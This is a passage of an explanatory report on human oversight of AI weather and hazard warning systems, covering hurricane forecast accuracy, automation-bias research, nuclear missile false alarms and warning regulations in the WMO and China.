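If a flood model gives 30 minutes' notice and an officer takes ten to check it, residents lose a third of their time to move. That may be justified if the officer often catches false alarms or corrects the area, but the agency should measure the delay instead of assuming that review has no downside. In an earthquake, even a fast officer could not finish reviewing the alert before the shaking arrived. Google's system could have given people in Türkiye at most 35 seconds of warning.

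An agency can also let an officer veto alerts instead of requiring approval. If alerts need approval, an officer who is busy or asleep can cause a missed warning. If they go out after, say, two minutes unless someone stops them, the same officer can let a false alarm through. The cost-loss rule can help an agency choose between the two, but an agency that uses a veto has to justify the length of the delay as well as the threshold.

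When people cannot review individual alerts, they oversee the rules for issuing them instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over weeks and redesign or retrain the system. It also includes compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The engineers who changed ShakeAlert's software after its false alert in Nevada were doing systemic oversight. Their changes came too late for the people who had already received that alert, but may prevent similar ones.

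### How the hurricane centre adopted AI models

The hurricane centre first used AI weather models in live forecasting during the 2025 season. Wallace Hogsett, then its science operations officer, describes the process in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The centre and its partners tested the models before using them for any operational decision. Google DeepMind's model, developed in partnership with the centre, ran experimentally during the season alongside AI models from NOAA and ECMWF. As forecasters gained experience with the AI models, they began to use them as guidance together with the older models.

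This was a cautious way to start, although testing and adoption overlapped and Hogsett mentions no score that a model had to reach before it was adopted. Cangialosi and colleagues also report that some models were not available reliably or in time for routine use. DeepMind's model was missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison below leaves those storms out.

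The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre in 2025, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The DeepMind figures are for its ensemble average. Within each ocean, both figures in a row are based on the same set of forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
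|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind had a smaller error than the official forecasts in 13 of the 16 comparisons. In the Atlantic, its advantage was largest at 60 and 72 hours, at about 18 per cent, but it was slightly less accurate at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage was 27 per cent at 96 hours. The centre's official forecasts there set accuracy records at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, but DeepMind was still more accurate from 36 hours onwards.

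The forecasters did better on wind strength. They had the smaller error at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, their error was smaller at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours, DeepMind's was smaller from 36 to 60 hours, and the two tied at 72 hours.

Hogsett nevertheless advised the public to focus on the official forecast because verification showed it to be the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The centre's own report contradicts this for storm tracks in 2025. The claim is better supported for wind strength, and it was probably true of tracks in earlier years. For 2023 to 2025 combined, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the consensus aids and better than every individual model in the comparison, which excluded DeepMind's model because it was too new. The report's summary also plays down the Atlantic result, calling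 DeepMind's short-range performance "slightly better", although the gap from 24 to 72 hours was between 15 and 18 per cent.

One season is a small sample. The 59 Atlantic forecasts at 120 hours came from a handful of storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. Forecasters could often see DeepMind's output when they made the official forecast, so the table compares people who had the model with the model on its own.

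### The 2026 season

The figures for 2026 are still preliminary, since the centre did not publish its report on 2025 until the following March. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled forecast errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30 per cent at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind strength, and a consensus aid did best. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind still led on tracks in mid-October. The season provides more evidence on Pacific storms than Atlantic ones, because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias.

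During Isaias, two physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late, whereas DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted its timing to within a few hours. These results come from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the centre, and he now speaks of "a big jump in skill". *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that, according to the centre's director, Michael Brennan, the official forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's did.

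Brennan sees continuity as a large part of what human forecasters add. A model may move its predicted landfall back and forth every six hours, while forecasters shift the official track gradually until they are confident that the change is real. Reversals are expensive for an island that has to prepare for a direct hit, stand down and prepare again. Average error can miss these reversals, as it did for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. Local 10 reports that DeepMind had by far the lowest track error for the storm, but its early forecasts jumped around. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner.

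The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, which is reasonable as long as it says so. But consistency should count in the forecasters' favour only alongside accuracy, because a forecast that never changed would be perfectly steady and often wrong. Software could also smooth a model's track by averaging its last few runs. The published comparison does not include a smoothed track, which would be a fairer benchmark for the official forecast than the raw model.

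The evidence of human skill is better for storms that strengthen suddenly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 correctly predicted more cases of rapid intensification than the real-time guidance did. The forecasters still missed some important cases. They badly underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico in 2025.

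The official forecast has its own targets under a 1993 federal law on government performance. The centre reported that it missed two targets in 2025, with an average Atlantic track error at 48 hours of 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and a wind error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10. A company that supplies a model has no duty to set such targets or report its results against them, although anyone can score the model's forecasts.

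### What forecasters say about AI guidance

Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the National Weather Service about one of two machine-learning models. One estimated the chance of severe hail, and the other identified the type of storm, such as isolated thunderstorms or a line of them. The researchers asked about the training data, inputs, developers and performance of the model, and let forecasters try out its output. They found that forecasters decided whether to trust guidance over time, rather than when they first saw it. A training course or an information sheet at launch is therefore unlikely to be enough for them to decide.

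A larger study, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, drew on interviews with 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. The forecasters were tentatively open to AI. Calling a product AI did not put them off and made some of them keener, though they generally preferred "machine learning". Several worried that AI would replace them or remove them from the process. They also said they would use whatever tools gave the public the best forecast.

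Both studies describe attitudes, and most of the interviews in the larger one took place before the abilities of global AI models were clear. A forecaster may sincerely claim to check everything and still accept a wrong forecast at four in the morning. Still, the unease has persisted as the models' scores have improved. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that he was a little uncomfortable depending on DeepMind's model because he did not know why it was right.

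### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by asking students to fly a simulated aircraft and watch a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded 59 per cent of the time, although the gauges were accurate. Students without the aid responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. A flood officer who waits for the model to raise an alert could miss a rising river in the same way.

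Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from a model, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. The task was close to the radiologists' ordinary work, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

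In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's wrong answers. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. An attribution map on a duty officer's screen could have the same effect.

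*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and provides the broadest evidence. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short when the AI alone outperformed people. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

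The hurricane results fit this pattern well. DeepMind's model was better on tracks, and forecasters who could use it produced worse tracks than it did. The model had no such lead on wind strength, and the official forecast was usually better there. Other explanations are possible. The model was in its first season in 2025, so forecasters had good reason to be careful with it, and they were aiming for continuity as well as accuracy. If they only needed time to learn how much weight to give the model, the gap should narrow, but the preliminary figures for 2026 show no narrowing yet.

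None of these experiments involved public warnings. Most participants worked alone on short tasks, had no colleagues to consult and faced no inquiry afterwards. Many of the experiments also contained far more errors than a good model would make. In the scan study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Fewer errors in real use could make checking harder, because an officer who has seen 200 good forecasts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. But weather forecasters have an advantage over many other people who oversee algorithms, because they usually find out within days whether they were right.

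### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Green starts from the finding that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and introduce errors of their own. If that is so, a rule requiring human oversight can help an agency justify a flawed algorithm it should have rejected, because the rule makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it safe.

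Having an officer approve alerts also shifts blame to that officer. The people who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how many officers to employ have more control over the result than the officer does. If a flood model misses a street and the officer had 90 seconds to approve the alert, an inquiry that asks only why the officer did not notice will overlook the more important decisions.

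Green proposes making the agency justify using the algorithm at all, rather than simply removing the person. The agency would also have to show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then review the case. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than the officer.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism of human oversight. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They still defend oversight as one layer of safety among several, provided that somebody tests it. In their account, a reviewer can provide real oversight only if they receive timely information about the risk, can notice and interpret it, have the authority and skill to act, and have an action that is feasible in the time left.

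*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. Overseers would, for example, serve for limited periods and make decisions collectively. A flood agency might manage this when choosing its model and alert threshold, but hardly for each alert during a storm.

After a storm, the agency can usually judge whether an officer was right to override the model by comparing the model's forecast, the officer's change and the outcome. It can therefore produce the evidence that Green asks for, and the hurricane centre already publishes much of it. This can be harder with many of the algorithms that worry critics, which score people, for example on whether a defendant will reoffend.

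That evidence gives a reason to keep people in charge of forecasting wind strength and turning forecasts into warnings, but a much weaker reason to let them redraw a track. It does not support a general claim that a human in the loop makes forecasts better. Hogsett's Q&A states that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the models and communicate the danger. That claim is plausible, since track error does not measure whether people understood the warning, but Green's critics and supporters should both want the agency to test it task by task.

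### Ways to keep review effective

One proposal is to have forecasters write down their own forecast before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea with 199 people who chose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. People using this design or one of two similar ones were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people given ordinary explanations, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency should expect complaints from its forecasters.

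The hurricane centre's three-hour cycle probably leaves time for forecasters to record their own forecast before seeing the model's, but a flash-flood desk may not have that time. The step could also make storm track forecasts worse if forecasters become attached to their first answer and give too little weight to a better model. It seems more promising for wind strength or local flooding. Even an occasional trial would let the agency score three forecasts: the forecaster's first one, the model's and the final one.

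Logged overrides provide similar evidence at less cost. Suppose officers change a model's track 40 times in a season. In 30 cases the change cuts the error by 5 kilometres, and in ten it adds 25. Counting only successes would make the officers look good, since they improved the track three times out of four. But their changes added 250 kilometres of error and removed only 150, so on average each change made the forecast 2.5 kilometres worse. The log should also include the forecasts that officers left alone, to show which model errors they missed. It should give the reasons for each change too, because a forecaster may have accepted a larger error to avoid alarming the wrong city for six hours.

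Drills with planted errors test what officers do when the model is wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not fully prevent insufficient checking. The sample was small and the plant was simulated, but an agency could easily adapt the idea. It could replay a past storm with a corrupted gauge reading or an old forecast swapped in, and see whether the officer notices.

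These drills must run on a separate training system, since a planted error in the live one could end up on people's phones. Showing that an individual forecaster misses fewer than one planted error in 20 would take 59 drills without a miss, just as testing a model takes 59 floods. At one drill a month, that is almost five years. An agency can learn sooner by pooling results across an office, which also shows which kinds of error everyone overlooks.

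These checks work only with enough staff. Storms strike many rivers at once, so a desk that is quiet for most of the year can receive 60 proposed alerts in an hour. A single officer would have one minute for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the agency needs five officers for that hour, or a rule that selects the 12 alerts most in need of review and releases the others automatically. An agency that does neither has in practice automated the decision, even if its procedures require human approval. Gaube and colleagues add that targets that reward quick acceptance discourage people from questioning the output, and that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of monitoring.

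Practising without the model guards forecasters against losing skill. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in workload, may have caused the drop. If the AI was the cause, the loss of skill took only a few months.

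Weather forecasters could lose skill in a similar way if they mostly confirm a good model's output, and they would notice only when its feed stopped. Regular shifts without AI guidance would keep them in practice, but during a live hurricane the people writing the warning would then lack the best available track forecast. Practising on past storms is safer. The forecaster can work through one using only the older models and observations, then compare the result with what the AI predicted and what the storm did.

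## Confirming a warning from an independent source

A forecaster who suspects that a model is wrong needs to check it against a source that the same fault has not affected. A second copy of the model would repeat the mistake, and a second officer looking at the same screen might too. When a false warning could do great harm, the usual safeguard is to require a second source of evidence that fails for different reasons. Missile warning is the most extreme case, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

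### Satellites and radars

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the two kinds of sensor in the American system. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars track the missile itself, starting some minutes later. The military calls the use of both kinds of evidence dual phenomenology. Sunlight can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce the radar track of a missile. Radars make different errors. In October 1979, one picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch.

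Waiting for a second source leaves less time to respond. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could have taken less. Requiring two sources also increases the risk of missing a real attack. If each source detects 95 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only about 90 per cent of attacks will be detected by both.

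The US military balances speed against false reports differently depending on the threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted American procedure from 2011. For attacks on the United States, the procedure requires unambiguous warning and measures how much of the threatened area both infrared sensors and radars cover. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it accepts more false reports so that warnings arrive faster. This fits the cost-loss rule, because soldiers who take shelter unnecessarily lose little, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch cannot be undone.

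### What a shared fault does to the odds

Suppose each of two sources gives a false alarm with probability *p* on any one occasion. The probability that both do so together is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between their false alarms. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which takes the amount by which joint false alarms exceed *p*² and divides it by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance for a single source. With *p* at 1 per cent, the results are:

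| Correlation *r* | Both wrong together | Compared with unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | The same |
| 0.1 | About 0.11% | 11 times as often |
| 0.5 | About 0.5% | 50 times as often |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times as often |

Even a weak correlation between the sources removes much of the protection, and the correlation is hard to detect from experience. With a correlation of *r* = 0.1, an agency would still have about a one in three chance of seeing no joint false alarm in 1,000 occasions. The agency therefore also has to look for what the sources share, such as a power supply, a data link or a computer.

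### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, investigated, and its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the alarm to test data that somebody had accidentally fed into the live computers. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, explains that software simulating an attack was running as a test, and its output reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not later reproduce. This corrects the many accounts that describe a training tape loaded by mistake.

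According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), US leaders recognised the error when they looked at the raw satellite data and saw no launches. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Another National Security Archive publication reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way. If so, the independent evidence did not prevent the false conclusion but allowed people to correct it in time. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers would no longer run tests on the live system.

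The next well-known alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts had caused the alarm. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

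Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. Some sensors also sent data directly to the command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers, and these direct feeds showed no missiles. The numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack and differed between command posts. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the error happened again and crews started their engines a second time.

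Hart and Goldwater list the changes that followed. NORAD stopped using attack messages to test its lines and added software that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data it was based on. It also installed a screen that showed its staff what it was sending to others, which they previously could not see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

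The sensors had worked properly in both cases. The false attack warnings came from the computers and links that handled the sensors' data, much as three of the false readings in the ShakeAlert case came from one communications fault. If officers had been able to see the satellite and radar data only through NORAD's computers, having two kinds of sensor would not have protected against these errors.

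### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new system of Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Forden and colleagues infer that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight directly into a satellite's infrared sensor. This is compatible with the explanation in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), which reports that people later attributed the alarm to software that could not handle such reflections.

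The five reports came from one satellite, and probably from sunlight on several clouds, so they did not confirm each other and were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. Soviet radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. At first this meant little, because the radars could give only about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites, and would not yet have detected a real missile. Petrov decided that the alarm was false mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, but the same reasoning would have failed against a small attack.

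The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep another satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It also relied on infrared light, so it was a less independent check than radar. But it viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once. Investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that had been rushed into service.

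In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine missile. Satellites probably reassured Russia's leaders that no missiles had been launched from bases in the United States. But the satellites did not cover the ocean areas from which submarines might fire, and a second source that detects nothing is reassuring only about the areas it covers.

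### When several AI models agree

A duty officer who sees three AI weather models predict the same flood may not have three independent sources, because many such models learned from the same reanalysis, ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* notes that ERA5 itself contains errors. It underestimates the strongest winds, so models trained only on it could all predict a cyclone that is too weak.

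Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured how much the errors of ten AI models overlap. They started all ten from ERA5 data on 30 dates and looked at large-scale atmospheric flow. The models shared about 50 per cent of their error variance after one day and about 60 per cent after five. If the models were equally accurate, 60 per cent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.56 between the errors of any two.

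This figure describes the size of errors, so it does not fit directly into the formula for false alarms. But suppose the errors follow a bell curve and each model gives a false alarm when its error is among the largest 1 per cent in one direction. Two models would give false alarms together about 0.16 per cent of the time, or 16 times as often as unrelated models. Their agreement would still be useful evidence, but much weaker than it seems.

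The common training data may not be the main reason for the shared errors. All ten models started from the same estimate of the weather, and some developments in the atmosphere are unpredictable for any model. Garg and colleagues deliberately left out physics-based models, so their study cannot show whether such models would have made different errors. They also treated ERA5 as the truth, so any error that all the models had copied from it would not have been counted.

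The National Weather Service states that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors and that this helps forecasters, but it does not report how correlated the errors are. The two types of model also differ less from each other than a satellite does from a radar. ECMWF's AI model starts from the physics-based system's analysis, so a bad analysis can mislead both.

Combining AI and physics-based models improves forecasts. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + *r*)/2. This reduces the typical error by 29 per cent when *r* is 0 and by 12 per cent when *r* is 0.56. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that blending ECMWF's AI ensemble with a physics-based ensemble from the Met Office improved temperature and wind forecasts for British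 sites. The gain was largest where the two ensembles had different kinds of error.

Another method adjusts the physics-based forecast towards the AI forecast while it runs. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports that this reduced errors in wind speed about five and a half kilometres up, in the tropics and both hemispheres, over 207 forecasts. But the adjustment itself causes some of the agreement between the two forecasts, so an agency that wants to use the physics-based forecast as a check should also keep a run without the adjustment.

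An observation is often a better check than another forecast, provided the model has not already used it. In Sallowford, the weeds in the river gauge would have misled both the model and an officer who checked the forecast against the gauge. A camera on the bridge or a call to someone living upstream would have been a more independent check.

### Auditing a secret system

Anyone can compare a flood warning with the river's level, but missile warning data are mostly secret. Checks on missile warning systems therefore depend on people who have security clearance and are independent enough of the command they are examining.

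In June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the American alarms. Hart visited the command centres, committee staff questioned officials, and the senators wrote a classified report and a public one, dated October. The Air Force's Inspector General reviewed the warning system in September. GAO had criticised NORAD's computers as early as 1978, and it issued a secret report in March 1980 and a public one in May 1981.

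The public reports described the failure in detail, including the fault in the message format and the repairs, and showed how often officers had to judge doubtful signals. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a second stage with more senior officials, and none reached the third, which would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater also reported that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications. Its spokesmen estimated that such data might occur two or three times a year.

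Publication also let readers see where the investigators disagreed. Hart and Goldwater blamed NORAD's outdated computers on slow purchasing rules and wanted an exemption. GAO found no evidence that the rules were at fault and blamed divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the task. The senators also rejected any suggestion that the United States had been close to nuclear war, while GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because crews can start a bomber's engines without anyone being close to ordering an attack.

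The public account was incomplete. The National Security Archive found a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter that mentioned another false alarm, on 28 May 1980. The public did not know of this alarm until 2012, when its details were still classified. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, which makes the official explanation less certain than it appeared.

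In 1985, GAO found that false events were continuing despite the investigations, and it found no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended.

Freedom of information requests can reveal a little. The procedure that Hayes studied was released through one, but censors had removed the ten measures of the system's performance. People can learn that the military measures how well its warnings work, but not the results.

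A learned model would make this kind of audit harder. Auditors with security clearance would need the same kinds of records that are needed to replay a flood forecast, and enough expertise to use them. The EU AI Act would not require any of this, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Policy on AI in nuclear warning

Governments have promised more about the decision to use nuclear weapons than about the warnings behind it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. This could cover missile warning, but it does not specify what evidence the person must see, so an officer who could only accept or reject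 a model's conclusion might satisfy the wording.

The United States is exploring wider use of AI for detecting threats. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes plans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in September 2026. The unit wants technology that combines data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks.

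Agahi thinks such tools might identify a false alarm sooner or detect a broken sensor. But a model may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat, and officials may rely on it too much. Agahi wants AI to support human judgement without replacing it.

The false alarms of 1980 suggest that officers using an AI model would need to see each sensor's data by a route that bypasses the model. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single score, a fault in the model can affect the apparent evidence from both, as NORAD's faulty equipment did. Without a separate route, officers have nothing independent to check the score against, and automation bias becomes more dangerous.

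Brown told Carter that the country had to keep relying on the people in the warning system because another malfunction might cause another false alarm. Human control also has critics, including the political scientist Scott Sagan. The National Security Archive summarises his argument that officials blamed chips and individual mistakes for what were partly failures of organisation and design. The same alarms might have led officers to take more dangerous steps during a period of serious tension or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

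Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with each other as a minimum step towards avoiding accidental war. They could probably tell each other about a rule requiring two kinds of evidence without revealing how well their sensors work. They would find it much harder to verify that another country follows such a rule in a crisis.

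## Legal rules on who may warn and what must be documented

Only a few governments own missile-warning satellites, so hardly anyone else could announce an attack. But anyone can download the weights of ECMWF's learned ensemble model, run it on rented hardware and post a cyclone forecast before the national weather service does. Many countries have laws on who may warn the public, most of them older than these models. Newer AI laws require organisations to document certain systems and keep people in charge of them. A flood-forecasting model can supply the main evidence for an official warning and still fall outside these laws.

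### One official voice

Under the "single-voice principle", the public should hear severe-weather warnings from one authority. Pan (2025), in *AI + Meteorology*, a presentation for the China Meteorological Administration, gives the usual reasons: several sources may send fragmented or exaggerated messages, and nobody may be answerable for them. A resident who gets an alert to leave from a phone app while the flood agency advises staying has to guess which to believe. An inquiry is also easier if one body had the duty to warn.

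The WMO strengthened this principle in October 2025, when its congress approved technical regulations on early warning services. According to the WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the regulations give countries a clear reference and are meant to help protect the role of weather and water services in issuing warnings through national legislation. Under the WMO's founding convention, member states must do their utmost to carry out such decisions, and any state that cannot must report this and explain why. The WMO cannot impose fines, so the regulations take effect mainly through national law. The congress also recognised that AI systems still have considerable trouble with local high-impact weather and river processes, and asked for tests and demonstrations before operational use.

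Restricting private warnings can also lead to deaths and financial losses. On the imaginary river that flooded on 20 days out of 1,000, the official model caught 15 floods. Suppose a private service catches three of the five that the model missed, and adds 30 false alarms. If protecting the town costs 1 million and prevents a loss of 20 million, the 33 extra warnings cost 33 million and save 60 million, a net gain of 27 million. Banning the private service would be a mistake unless the lost trust from each false alarm did more than 0.9 million in damage. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust, so the case for a ban is partly unsettled. The calculation also leaves out a worse possibility, that people ignore an official warning because a private service has given the all-clear.

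A ban on private warnings is hardest to defend where the official service is weak. In a country with no other earthquake warnings, outlawing Google's alerts would leave people with none, even though those alerts failed badly in Türkiye. Private forecasts also give outsiders something to compare with official forecasts, as DeepMind's hurricane tracks did.

American companies may publish forecasts and sell warnings to their customers, but federal criminal law makes it an offence to pass off a false forecast or warning as one from the government weather service. This protects people from impostors, but they still have to judge private warnings for themselves, which is hard during a tornado.

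### China's rules for AI weather services

China has one of the strictest versions of the single-voice principle. Under Article 22 of the Meteorology Law, which Pan quotes, only stations run by the meteorological authorities may issue forecasts and severe-weather warnings to the public. The law dates from 1999, so the ban on other issuers long predates AI weather models. The text published as the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国气象法（2016年修订）* (2016) is the law's third amendment. A company with an excellent AI model may still forecast for paying clients, but it may give the general public only the forecasts and warnings that the official stations have issued.

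On 23 April 2025, the China Meteorological Administration and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules specifically for AI, effective 1 June 2025. *Measures for AI meteorological application services of China promulgated* (Liu, 2025) calls them the first legal standard of this kind among the WMO's members.

Organisations that provide weather information must register with the provincial meteorological authority. Their data must be lawfully obtained and labelled with its source and any limits on its use. MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025) adds that they need management systems, technical safeguards and formal complaint channels. Liu also lists a safety review of algorithms and a review of information before release. A provider could satisfy the complaints requirement without correcting the bad alerts people report.

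China's general rules for online services also require providers to file their algorithms and carry out security assessments. According to the Guangzhou municipal government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a provider of recommendation algorithms whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of its safety and a text for publication. The general rules may apply very unevenly to weather models, because a public storm alert clearly mobilises people but a wind forecast sold to one power company hardly does.

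The regulator learns from such a filing who runs an algorithm and what its owner thinks of the risks. The guide does not call for a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which would be much better evidence of whether a warning model works. Three months after the Measures took effect, Pan listed a quality inspection system for AI among the things still to be built.

The labelling duty is easier to check. Providers must label AI-generated weather products so that people can judge their reliability and trace their source. China's general labelling rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, distinguish visible labels, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, from hidden ones in the file's data. They define generated content as text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, which covers an AI-written bulletin. It is less clear whether a bulletin needs a label if a forecaster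 wrote every word but took all the rainfall figures from a learned model, although the figures matter more than the wording to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45 on Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Service* (2025) reports that the national meteorological authority guides, supervises and manages the use of AI in weather services, while the internet regulator handles related administrative work. That authority, the China Meteorological Administration, therefore oversees private weather models while also running its own AI models and issuing the country's warnings. It has the expertise to supervise, but it has a conflict of interest when a private model forecasts better than its own.

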